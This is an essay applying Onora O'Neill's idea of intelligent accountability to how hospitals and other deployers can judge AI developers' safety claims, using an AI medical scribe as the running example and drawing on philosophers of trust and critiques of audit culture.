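# Trustworthiness Before Trust: Onora O'Neill's Intelligent Accountability and What It Asks of AI Developers and Deployers

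## Background: AI companies' claims and the people who must judge them

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill uses the term "intelligent accountability" for a way of making institutions answer for their work. Independent people who understand the work judge it and report their findings in terms the public can use. O'Neill proposed the idea in 2002, with hospitals, schools and universities in mind, to replace much of the auditing and target-setting of the day. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish many statements about how safe and capable their products are, and other people have to decide whether to believe them.

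Imagine an ordinary case in which a hospital in Ontario is thinking of buying an AI scribe, a program that turns the speech in a consultation into draft notes for the doctor. Bottrell (2026), in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust*, reports that the province's College of Physicians and Surgeons permits doctors to use AI and in some cases encourages it, and that scribes can cut the time doctors spend on paperwork, but that patients are hesitant. The seller sends the hospital a statement from the developer of the scribe's AI model, which says the model is safe for clinical documentation. Someone at the hospital, perhaps a medical director with two weeks to decide and no background in computing, must judge whether to rely on this claim.

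The director can learn little from this sentence. "Safe" might mean that the notes are accurate, that the recordings stay private, or only that the model will not give dangerous advice to a user who asks for it. The director also cannot tell who tested the model, or on whose consultations. If the scribe writes "fifteen milligrams" where the doctor said "fifty", and the tired doctor signs the note, the patient may get the wrong dose without ever having heard of the company that built the model. A council considering a model to sort housing applications is in much the same position, with tenants in place of patients.

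### Developers, deployers and their documents

The company that builds an AI model is its developer. An organisation that uses the model on or for other people is a deployer, in this case the hospital. Often a software firm rents the model from the developer and sells the finished scribe to the hospital. The patient, who knows least about how the model behaves and has the most to lose, then depends on the doctor to read the draft properly. The doctor depends on the hospital to have chosen a decent tool, the hospital depends on the software firm, and the firm depends on the developer.

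The developer also depends on the hospital. It has never seen the wards and does not know how noisy they are, which languages the patients speak or how carefully the doctors check a draft at the end of a night shift. Even a scrupulous developer can say only so much about whether its model is safe there, and it has to rely on the hospital for the rest.

Developers base their statements on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system does. The maker of a scribe might play it two hundred recorded consultations and ask doctors to count the errors in the notes. A benchmark is a standard test, such as a fixed set of medical exam questions, that many developers run so that others can compare their systems. A model can do well on exam questions and still mishear a patient with a strong accent, so it matters to the hospital which kind of test the developer used to support the word "safe".

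Leading developers publish most of what they tell outsiders about safety in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. It can run past a hundred pages. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. The card can still be useful, as can the financial accounts that companies draw up themselves, but a hospital reading it gets only the developer's version.

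A safety framework is a developer's published set of commitments about which risks it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. For example, a developer might promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that crosses the threshold until stronger protections are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, are safety frameworks.

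Developers do not write system cards or safety frameworks with the medical director in mind, and the director could read both in full and still not know whether to buy. A system card covers a general-purpose model that thousands of firms will build on, so it may not mention scribes. A safety framework deals mainly with catastrophic risks, which do not include a misheard dose.

### Onora O'Neill and the Reith Lectures

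O'Neill was born in Northern Ireland in 1941, took a doctorate at Harvard and taught at Columbia University before returning to Britain in 1977, according to Baty's *In the news* (2002). She has spent a fair part of her life running the kind of institution she writes about. She was principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, from 1992 to 2006 and chaired Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016. Academia Europaea's *Onora O'Neill* lists her life peerage in 1999, her presidency of the British Academy from 2005 to 2009, and the Holberg and Berggruen prizes, both in 2017. She sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, outside any party group.

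O'Neill is a Kantian. Immanuel Kant held, roughly, that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow. O'Neill put the point more simply in *Onora O'Neill* (Reisz, 2020), where she said that to give someone a reason is to offer "something you can understand, follow and adopt". Much of her work on trust seems to apply this idea. If people cannot follow an account, it gives them no reason to rely on anyone. Her hostility to deception is also Kantian, since deceivers exempt themselves from rules they need everyone else to keep.

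O'Neill gave the 2002 Reith Lectures, an annual series of talks on BBC radio, in response to two developments. Journalists and pollsters were reporting a deepening "crisis of trust" in doctors, politicians, police and business, and for about two decades British governments had been trying to make public services more accountable through targets, detailed record-keeping, inspections and league tables. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill (2002) asked whether this new accountability was supporting trust or undermining it. She doubted that the crisis was what people took it to be, and she thought that much of the new accountability was damaging the work it measured.

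The lectures were popular with university staff, who were living under audits and league tables at the time. Baty also noted that Cambridge dons mischievously considered O'Neill well qualified to talk about public cynicism. She had sat on the university's governing council while it wasted millions on a bungled accounting system, and the council took the blame. A reader may reasonably wonder whether an insider's complaint about inspectors deserves much sympathy, and any proposal for gentler oversight of a powerful institution has to answer that doubt.

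O'Neill had already begun to write about trust in medicine. Warnock (2002), in *New cynics will never flourish*, reviewed the Reith book together with *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, which came out of O'Neill's Gifford Lectures of 2001. After 2002 she carried the argument into one field after another:

- In October 2005, at a Cambridge conference on confidence in national exams, O'Neill (2005), in *Assessment, Public Accountability and Trust*, gave her most compact definition of intelligent accountability.
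- In March 2009, with the banks in ruins, O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, told an audience at Gresham College in London what audit is for.
- In June 2013 O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, condensed the whole position into a ten-minute TED talk.
- In January 2017 O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing written with the head of Citi UK, applied it to corporations.
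- In 2022 (2021 by some listings) came a short book, *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, about what happens to these standards online.

### Trust, reliance and accountability

O'Neill uses "trust" to mean relying on someone's claims or commitments without a guarantee. If the hospital had proof that every note would be correct, it would not need to trust anyone. Trust is also specific to a task. O'Neill might trust her family doctor to diagnose and treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Similarly, the medical director only needs to decide whether to believe this company about these notes, not whether AI companies in general deserve trust.

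Most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. People rely on a chair to hold them, but nobody thinks the chair has let them down morally when it breaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to show that people can merely rely on each other too. A colleague always brings too much lunch to work, and you have got used to eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, you have no grounds to feel betrayed, because the colleague never undertook to feed you. For Hawley, such a commitment separates trust from reliance. Annette Baier instead thought that trust means counting on another person's goodwill.

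O'Neill's argument does not depend much on any of this. The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of the influence of her research, observes that she does not directly address what trust is, and asks instead when people should find others trustworthy. This is probably the more useful question for the medical director. Still, Hawley's distinction helps somewhat in the case of the scribe. The hospital relies on the software, much as it relies on its lifts, but it trusts, or declines to trust, the company that made the statement.

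Trustworthiness is the quality that ought to earn trust. In O'Neill's account, it consists of honesty, competence and reliability in a specific matter, and all three are necessary. Reliability means being consistently honest and competent. O'Neill has friends who are honest and competent, but she would not ask them to post a letter because they forget. A developer could fail in the same way if it tested one model carefully and then rushed the next one out.

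Hawley defines trustworthiness more simply, as living up to your commitments. Metapsychology's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy* adds that many commitments are implicit and arise from conventions and mutual expectations. I think this usefully supplements O'Neill's list. For example, a company that markets an AI scribe to hospitals has arguably taken on duties that aren't in its contract, such as telling customers when it discovers that the scribe mishears doses.

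A claim is a statement about how things are, and a commitment is an undertaking to do something. O'Neill illustrates the difference with a road accident in which one driver gives an account of how his car was damaged and the other promises to pay for the repair. To judge the account, you ask whether it is true, and you might look at the dent. You can't check the promise this way because the payment hasn't happened yet, so you ask what sort of person is making it, whether he has the money and whether he has kept such promises before. System cards consist mostly of claims and safety frameworks mostly of commitments, so a reader who checks both in the same way will misjudge at least one of them.

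Accountability means requiring someone to explain and justify their performance to others who can judge it and attach consequences. In school exams, for example, an examiner judges a pupil's work by marking it. A ministry or a parent then uses the marks to judge the school, which gains or loses as a result. O'Neill calls this second judgement "second-order", since it is built on other judgements and inherits their flaws.

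In the audit lecture, O'Neill said that accountability should give institutions an incentive to behave well and give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. She warned that evidence which serves one purpose may not serve the other. For example, a long system card might be very useful to a regulator with a technical staff but nearly useless to a medical director. Intelligent accountability is meant to serve both purposes. In the 2005 formulation, independent bodies make an informed judgement of what an institution has done and communicate the results intelligibly. The earlier Reith Lectures also included some margin for institutions to govern themselves.

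None of this removes the need for trust. O'Neill says that "trust-free accountability is a mirage." If the hospital hires an expert to examine the scribe, it has to decide whether to trust the expert.

### Carrying the theory over to AI

O'Neill developed her theory for people and institutions, and others have done most of the work of applying it to AI. Her examples are doctors, teachers, police officers, auditors and banks. When she turned to technology, she wrote mainly about communication. The notes to her lecture *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019) cite books and reports on social media platforms, disinformation and personal data. *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication* (Aytac, 2023) describes O'Neill's later book as arguing that digital networks let messages reach far more people but make it harder for those people to assess what they receive, largely because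 they cannot tell who is speaking.

Aytac objects that anonymity cannot be the root problem, since everyone already knows which few corporations control the platforms. The objection also applies to AI, because the medical director knows which company called the model safe, and knowing this hardly helps.

O'Neill's theory has been applied to a new field before. In 2012 Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry into the British press called her as an expert witness. According to the University of Cambridge, the final report endorsed her view that the public has an interest in being able to assess the evidence behind what newspapers print. The standards she had worked out for doctors and teachers also made sense for editors. Applying them to AI developers does not look harder, since these are companies that make claims and commitments, and O'Neill has written about companies.

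It is less clear whether the model itself can be trusted. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1996 that machinery can be relied on but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which allows for trusting an artificial agent. Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* that no one should trust AI, and that engineers should build it so that people can be held accountable for it. The hospital can decide whether to buy a scribe without settling that dispute, because what it has to judge is a company's claims about a product.

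The school inspectors and financial auditors in O'Neill's examples work in old professions, with long experience of what good and bad practice look like. The hospital cannot so easily draw on such experience, because people have been testing general-purpose AI models for only a few years and still disagree about how to do it. The developer may also replace the model within months, leaving the hospital with careful evidence about a product it no longer uses.

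## Why the aim is trustworthiness and not more trust

Onora O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that three clichés are misconceived: that trust has greatly declined, that there should be more of it, and that the task is to rebuild it. She calls the aim of having more trust "stupid". People who build, sell or regulate AI often express that aim when they say that the public needs to trust it more.

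Her argument has three premises:

1. Other people give trust or withhold it, so an institution cannot produce it directly.
2. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only when it is well placed.
3. To place trust well, people need evidence of the other party's honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand.

If these claims are right, an institution should work on being trustworthy, give people usable evidence of that, and leave them to decide whether to trust it.

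The first premise sounds too strong, since advertisers and swindlers produce trust all the time, and O'Neill conceded in the audit lecture that ill-placed trust can be valuable to people in the business of duping others. But an institution cannot make trust well placed by influencing the people who give it, because whether trust is well placed depends on what the institution is like. All it can properly do is behave well and let people see that it does. O'Neill's example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back and refunds her without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, which she counts as very good evidence that it means what it says.

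O'Neill's favourite case for the second premise is Bernard Madoff, who, as O'Neill and Bardrick recount, conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. Madoff's clients, some of them finance professionals, already trusted him. O'Neill also gives a case of the opposite mistake. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk. A general campaign for more trust might have helped these parents, but it would only have increased the losses of Madoff's clients.

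The third premise concerns evidence, which has to be about the right task. Even then it can mislead, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, since they did not know she had never been to medical school.

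O'Neill does not think that evidence alone settles whom to trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes O'Neill's earlier writing that people give and refuse trust in ways that "often go beyond or fall short of that evidence". They sometimes trust a person with a mediocre record, and two countries could hardly sign a peace treaty otherwise. So the third premise is best read as saying that evidence should guide trust without dictating it. A hospital could reasonably take a chance on a new software firm with no record, provided it checks the first few hundred notes and can end the contract.

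### Why polls are poor evidence

Claims about trust usually come from opinion polls. In the audit lecture O'Neill cited a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. She objects that such questions ask for one attitude to a whole type of person. If a pollster asked whether you trust fishmongers, she says, you would sensibly reply "To do what?", and you might add that you trust some of them and not others. A judgement about a particular fishmonger can be wrong because it ought to fit the evidence about that fishmonger, whereas general attitudes can, in O'Neill's phrase, "float free of evidence", so the 90% figure would not have helped a patient of Alemi's.

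You also can't learn much from other people's trust about where to place your own. O'Neill mocks advertisements claiming that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong ("they jolly well can"). She allows one exception in a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, where she says consumer rankings can help people place trust if a representative sample of customers rates a standardised product. A public poll about "AI" meets neither condition. But if fifty fairly chosen hospitals had all used the same version of the same scribe and reported how many errors their doctors found, the medical director ought to take those reports seriously.

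O'Neill has not always read the polls the same way. In 2009 she said they generally showed trust falling, and she wondered why decades of stricter accountability had not stopped the fall. In the TEDx talk she said there was not much evidence of a decline, because people still mistrust journalists and politicians and still trust judges and nurses. They can't both be right about the same polls, but her argument doesn't depend on either claim. Even if trust had fallen by half, we would still need to know whether the lost trust had been well placed.

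### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group is considering 100 suppliers of AI tools, of which 60 are trustworthy and 40 are not. If it trusts 50 of them at random, it will on average pick 30 trustworthy suppliers and 20 untrustworthy ones. If it becomes more trusting and picks 80 at random, those averages rise to 48 and 32.

Now suppose it judges each supplier on evidence that is right 80% of the time. It accepts 48 of the 60 trustworthy suppliers (80%) and wrongly accepts 8 of the 40 untrustworthy ones (20%), for a total of 56.

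| Method | Suppliers trusted | Trust well placed | Trust misplaced | Trustworthy suppliers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust 50 at random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Trust 80 at random | 80 | 48 | 32 | 12 |
| Judge each on evidence | 56 | 48 | 8 | 12 |

In each of the last two rows, the hospital group trusts 48 good suppliers. But the group that trusts 80 suppliers at random also trusts 24 more bad ones than the group that looks at evidence. A pollster who asked only how many suppliers each group trusted would still rank the group that chose at random first.

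The example also shows where O'Neill's argument is weaker. When most suppliers are good, blindly trusting more of them is sometimes reasonable. If a good supplier brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of L, each extra supplier picked at random brings 0.6 − 0.4L on average, which is positive as long as L is below 1.5. Trusting all 100 brings 60 − 40L, while judging them on evidence brings 48 − 8L, so judging is better only when L is above 0.375. Collecting evidence is hardly worth it if the worst outcome is a dull biscuit, but blind trust is a terrible policy if a patient could get the wrong dose, because L is then very large.

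Untrustworthy suppliers have a motive to look good, so the evidence may expose fewer than 80% of them. If it exposes only half, the hospital group accepts 20 bad suppliers, as many as when it picked 50 at random, though it still gets its 48 good ones. If the evidence is right 80% of the time but only 10 of the 100 suppliers are trustworthy, the group accepts 8 good suppliers and 18 bad ones. More than two thirds of its trust is then misplaced, even though it judged as carefully as before. Careful buyers can't make up for a shortage of trustworthy suppliers, which seems a good reason to put trustworthiness first and not merely tell the public to be more discerning.

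### What a survey of 48,000 people found

The largest recent survey on the subject has the same limitation as the imaginary pollster. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with partial funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The samples were mostly representative, although people over 65 were slightly underrepresented in eight countries.

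Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Each person read a description of the subject and then said how willing they were to trust it. This is better than asking about "AI" without describing it, because people may imagine different things. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness was highest for healthcare AI, at 52%, and lowest for human resources AI, at 42%. By country, it ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

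These are careful measurements of attitudes, but they don't show whether the Nigerians or the Finns are nearer the truth. "Healthcare AI" covers systems that find tumours well and systems that find them badly, so the right answer depends on which system is meant. The survey also reports that 58% of people see AI as trustworthy, which is easy to misread as a finding about AI itself when it is still a measure of opinion. The researchers did not test any AI systems, so they had nothing to compare the opinions with.

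The same goes for changes over time. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Japan it fell from 43% to 21%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had probably learned more about what the tools can and cannot do and become more considered in relying on them. If so, the fall was an improvement, but it was a mistake if people instead grew more suspicious just as the systems got better. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and neither could a newer or larger one, because it would still measure attitudes. This applies to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which reports for Gallup that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries while trust varies widely.

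The most useful result for O'Neill's argument is probably about how people behave. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These people are admitting that they placed trust badly, so too little trust is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Policies that aim at trust or adoption

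Many people draw roughly that conclusion. Gillespie and colleagues themselves call trust central to the acceptance and adoption of AI, and to getting its full benefits. Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI for proposing in 2019 that people should have a relationship of trust with the technology. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) describe such efforts as based on the thought that societies will get the full benefit of AI only if they can establish trust in it.

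Kelp and Simion (2024) make a serious argument for encouraging trust in AI. In *Trustworthy AI*, they point out that AI systems are much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people will suffer if they refuse to rely on them. They hope that a sound philosophical account of trustworthy AI will help get people to trust such systems. Refusing a good diagnostic system is the same kind of mistake as refusing the MMR vaccine, and O'Neill has no reason to defend it. But the cancer case only supports trust in a system that someone has shown to be good at finding cancer. It doesn't support trusting AI in general, or trusting an AI scribe because a different product can read scans.

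One way to test a policy for raising trust is to ask whether it would work just as well for a bad product. A reassuring advertisement or a friendly name for the scribe would. Publishing error rates found by an independent hospital would not, because a bad scribe's rates would be high. Durán and Pozzi report the philosopher Jonathan Tallant's view that efforts to promote trust in automated cars are nothing but marketing. This is too harsh if it includes measures like publishing error rates. The European group, for example, also drew up seven requirements for the systems themselves, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, and a company that met them would have done more than improve its image.

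The temptation to simply aim for more trust shows up even in O'Neill's own briefing with Bardrick of Citi UK, where O'Neill warned against it. Bardrick agreed that a bank has to earn trust and can't demand it, but then described "a set of desired reputations" with the bank's stakeholders as the ultimate goal. A bank can get a good reputation by deserving it or by managing it, and if reputation is the goal, the bank has no particular reason to choose deserving it, which is harder.

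Adoption targets have a similar fault. A hospital that aims to have 90% of its doctors using the scribe by spring can reach that target whether or not the doctors read the drafts they sign.

### Baier, Jones and Hawley on what trust is

O'Neill says little about motives in her premises, but some philosophers, including Annette Baier, think trust is about motives. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes Baier as distinguishing reliance on people's goodwill from reliance on their "dependable habits" or fear. On this view, a hospital that relies on a company to behave well because the company fears a lawsuit does not trust the company.

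Karen Jones once held a view like Baier's and later criticised it. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she argues that if goodwill means friendly feelings, it is too much to ask, since a doctor in a foul mood can still look after you properly. If it is stretched to cover honesty, conscientiousness and so on, it means little more than having some good motive. Goodwill would also be an awkward test for the medical director, because it is hard to detect in a company and a supplier who wishes the patients well may still sell a scribe that mistranscribes doses.

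On Jones's own proposal, which is more useful here, a person is trustworthy towards you in some area if she is competent in it and would treat your counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Self-interest is not enough, which Jones illustrates with an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends regimental money to a merchant called Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends and Trifonov no longer needs him, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

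The story is a problem for O'Neill, because she wants accountability to work partly through incentives, and incentives appeal to self-interest. A company that reports faults only because it fears a fine is reliable as long as someone can fine it. O'Neill seems to have seen this, since the audit lecture includes motivation with honesty, competence and reliability as something to judge. The TEDx talk leaves motivation out, but it probably belongs on the list. The medical director could ask what this company did the last time it stood to lose money by telling customers about a fault.

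O'Neill's slogan is "trustworthiness before trust", but Jones also points out that trust sometimes comes first and brings trustworthiness about. Parents tell children that others are counting on them in the hope that they will live up to it, and they often do. Jones leaves open when it is justified to trust people in this hope. It makes most sense when the person notices your trust and being let down would do you little harm. A company with thousands of customers is unlikely to be moved by one hospital's faith in it, and the patients would bear the risk. The slogan looks right for large organisations dealing with strangers, though it is too simple for families and friendships.

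Katherine Hawley holds that living up to your commitments is enough to make you trustworthy, whatever your motive. This fits companies better than an account based on goodwill, but Simion and Kelp object that it allows someone to be trustworthy by committing to very little. They imagine a self-driving car that will not undertake to drive you anywhere. Similarly, a developer whose only statement is that its model "may make mistakes" would count as trustworthy because it has committed to almost nothing. Hawley can answer that the company's role also brings implicit commitments, but the hospital still has to find out whether the company is competent to meet them.

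All three accounts are therefore compatible with the second and third premises. Whether trust is a response to goodwill, responsiveness or commitment, people can be wrong about who has that quality, and they need evidence to avoid such mistakes.

### Whether an AI system can be trustworthy

So far the discussion has been about trusting companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself, which assumes that people can trust both. Ryan thinks they can trust only the makers. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. That is enough for trust on what philosophers call the rational account, where trusting someone is just predicting that they will perform. But Ryan argues that it is only reliance, because trust also requires that the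 other party either cares about you or can bear responsibility for letting you down, and an AI system can do neither.

Ryan illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and Johnny refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, since Johnny could not have done otherwise.

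Ryan's practical worry is that a manufacturer could avoid blame for a crash caused by a car's software by pointing to the car's autonomy. Hatherley makes the same point about medicine, where people hold the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible when a system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies. Both would call such systems reliable rather than trustworthy. Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. The general-purpose models behind today's scribes do not fit that description very well, so his claims about what AI lacks would need to be argued again for them. His worry about blame still applies, since a company could point to the autonomy of a more capable model with even more conviction.

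Simion and Kelp disagree. They think that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet your obligations, and that AI systems have obligations of a kind because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it doesn't, even though it can't have good intentions. An AI system can get its functions from its designers' intentions or from the history of its type, as when people keep making cancer-detection systems because earlier ones detected cancer. If the two conflict, the history takes precedence. A system that misses simple tumours because of a design flaw may work exactly as designed, but it fails to do what such systems are for, so it is less trustworthy than one that spots them.

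The critics whom Kelp and Simion answer press on several points:

- Fei Song objects that if AI could be trusted it could also betray us, which seems absurd. She suggests that people should instead trust the whole network of humans and machines, provided that the humans have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it works perfectly. The debate continues, and *Beyond the algorithm* sets out to rework the network account.
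- Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that it only has to do so when working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs has not failed at anything.
- J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup bring up YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could meet all its obligations while spreading conspiracy theories, and the account would then call it maximally trustworthy.

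Kelp and Simion accept that last result, with a qualification. They consider the recommender trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as a gangster who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. This is consistent and fits O'Neill's question "To do what?" well, but it makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" nearly useless to a buyer on its own. A scribe might be excellent at producing notes that doctors sign quickly, but that isn't what the hospital would want to know.

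Some accounts fall in between. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for use during childbirth, suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to those who make and deploy it. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as part of an institution. They limit their account to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, as when a council sorts housing applications. They argue that such a system is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts and comes with public evidence of both. The last condition is very close to O'Neill's view, though it is debatable whether evidence is part of being trustworthy or only what other people need to recognise it.

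O'Neill's argument does not depend on who is right in this dispute. If Ryan is right, the hospital should look for honesty in the developer and the software firm, and for competence and reliability in how they build, test and maintain the scribe. It also needs evidence about the scribe itself, because relying on a bad tool hurts patients whether or not anyone calls it trust. If Simion and Kelp are right, the scribe can be trustworthy too, but the hospital still needs evidence that it is. Kelp and Simion give the example of a trustworthy person whom a prankster has surrounded with misleading evidence, and they say that nobody ought to trust that person.

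On either view, a person or company has to answer for the scribe, because a hospital can't fine the scribe or end its career. Kelp and Simion can accept this, since they hold that moral rules govern how people use and modify AI systems but don't affect how trustworthy the systems are.

Honesty is the hardest of O'Neill's three standards to apply to a machine. Ryan's reasons for denying that AI can be trusted seem to count against calling it honest too. Simion and Kelp might offer a substitute. They think the practice of telling people things malfunctions when speakers don't know what they are talking about. By that standard, a scribe should record only what the doctor and patient said. In practice this may differ little from honesty. If the scribe marks a dose as "high confidence", the medical director needs to know how often doses with that mark have been correct.

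## How audits and targets can damage the work they measure

British governments began collecting much more evidence in the 1980s, which seems natural if people need evidence to place trust well. O'Neill criticises the results on several grounds.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, named the trend in his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*. Audit had once mainly meant an outside accountant checking an organisation's books. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) lists other kinds that had emerged in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, including medical, teaching, environmental and value-for-money audits. He also argues that audits impose their own values, often with unintended harmful effects.

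Power complained that a narrow kind of audit had pushed out more local and face-to-face ways of answering for one's work. He did not want to abolish audits, and wrote in The Independent on the day the pamphlet came out that without strict outside oversight, both business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste.

O'Neill borrowed Power's phrase for the Reith Lectures. In one of her examples, external examiners in universities lost influence when the government brought in centrally planned assessments of teaching. Critics call the result "audit culture", meaning the control of institutions through standardised targets, indicators, record-keeping and inspection.

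The phrase is more widely used than the evidence for it warrants. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, remarks on its extraordinary success for an academic paper, especially one about audit. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, an essay reconsidering his book, conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support. He added that researchers had yet to show that the audit explosion had happened outside Britain.

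### What O'Neill thinks goes wrong

A performance indicator, such as an exam pass rate or an AI benchmark score, is a measurable stand-in for the quality that matters. O'Neill complains that officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that even the people who devise them know they are substitutes for the real aim. Police forces, for instance, report how many crimes they clear up. Some crimes are much easier to clear up than others, so one force can report better figures than its neighbour without being better at policing.

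Targets can also conflict. When O'Neill gave the lectures, the government was about to tell universities to admit half of each age group and also to maintain their standards. Hospitals had to put emergencies first, and then faced criticism for postponing routine operations. A hospital with spare beds and surgeons could have done both, but the National Health Service (NHS) had too little spare capacity. Managers given conflicting targets have to fudge at least one of them. One of O'Neill's examples is less convincing. She thinks universities may be unable to judge applicants on ability and promise and also admit a more socially representative intake. They could do both if exam grades understate the promise of poorer applicants.

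Record-keeping takes time away from the work. O'Neill says that police procedures for preparing cases had become so demanding that fewer criminals came to court, and that doctors had less time to listen to patients. Professionals also compile records to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. She gives no figures for any of this. Whether the paperwork is worth the time depends on what problems it helps people find.

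Governments said that league tables and complaint procedures made professionals answerable to the public. O'Neill replies that hospitals and schools really had to answer to regulators, government departments and funders. *School Accountability in England* (Acquah, 2013) offers some support for this. It separates "hierarchical" accountability to officials from "market" accountability to parents, who can take their children elsewhere. The threat from parents was often weak. Acquah cites a finding that only 1.5% of secondary schools opened or closed between 2003 and 2004, and popular schools had limited room to expand.

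### The example of school exams

O'Neill used schools as an example in the 2005 talk. Pupils in England take GCSE exams at 16, and many take A levels at 18. Examiners grade each pupil in each subject, officials convert the grades into points or count the good ones, and newspapers rank schools by the results. Parents use the rankings to choose a school, and each school's funding depends on how many pupils it attracts.

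If an A is worth 10 points and a B is worth 8, a pupil with As in three easy subjects has 30 points and a pupil with Bs in physics, German and mathematics has 24. The higher total shows better performance only if an A takes the same achievement in every subject, and O'Neill sees little convincing evidence that it does. She says that grades have "no genuine unit of account". They can't be added up like the pounds in a school's budget, which are all worth the same. Selective universities behave as if they agree, and some discount an A in General Studies, give extra weight to German or physics, or set their own aptitude tests.

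University places and schools' reputations still depend on the points, so pupils and schools have a reason to prefer subjects in which high grades are easy to get. Modern languages have a reputation for being hard, and fewer state school pupils took them once the government made them optional at GCSE. O'Neill expects schools to respond to such a drop by cutting back language teaching, after which even a pupil with a gift for languages may be wise to avoid them. Officials changed what schools taught by trying to find out how well they were teaching.

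If a school is scored on its number of grades from A to C, raising a pupil from a D to a C improves the score, but raising another from an F to an E does not. Schools therefore have an incentive to spend extra effort on pupils near the boundary between D and C. At worst, O'Neill says, they have an incentive to massage the statistics.

For all this, parents get only a ranking. After the Reith Lectures, a local journalist asked O'Neill why she was sceptical about league tables, and O'Neill asked what was good about them. The journalist answered that without them you could not be sure your children were at a better school than other children. O'Neill thinks the journalist had understood the tables perfectly. They only compare schools, so a school can come top in a town where every school is bad.

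An indicator can be worth improving even if nobody can perfect it. O'Neill doubts that a better one would help, because experience suggests that each new indicator will also have perverse effects, but this is too pessimistic. According to Acquah, England used "value-added" rankings between 2002 and 2005, which adjusted for what pupils had achieved before secondary school. A school could no longer do well simply by admitting able children, although the new scores did nothing about the unit of account.

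### Rewarding good conduct and informing outsiders

In her 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill wanted accountability both to reward good conduct and to inform outsiders. Financial audit can do both. Managers know they will suffer if the auditors express reservations about the accounts, and investors who could never check the books themselves can look for a clean audit before they invest their savings.

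Some accountability systems do little to help people judge whether professionals are trustworthy, even when they are. Doctors have to give patients long consent forms before an operation, and O'Neill thinks these doctors are probably trustworthy. But many patients can't understand the forms, so their signatures protect the hospital from being sued and do little to help them judge the surgeon. She notes that in American hospital dramas one doctor will shout to another, "have you consented her?", as if consent were something the doctor does to the patient. A short, honest explanation would help patients more, but it would not meet the official standard.

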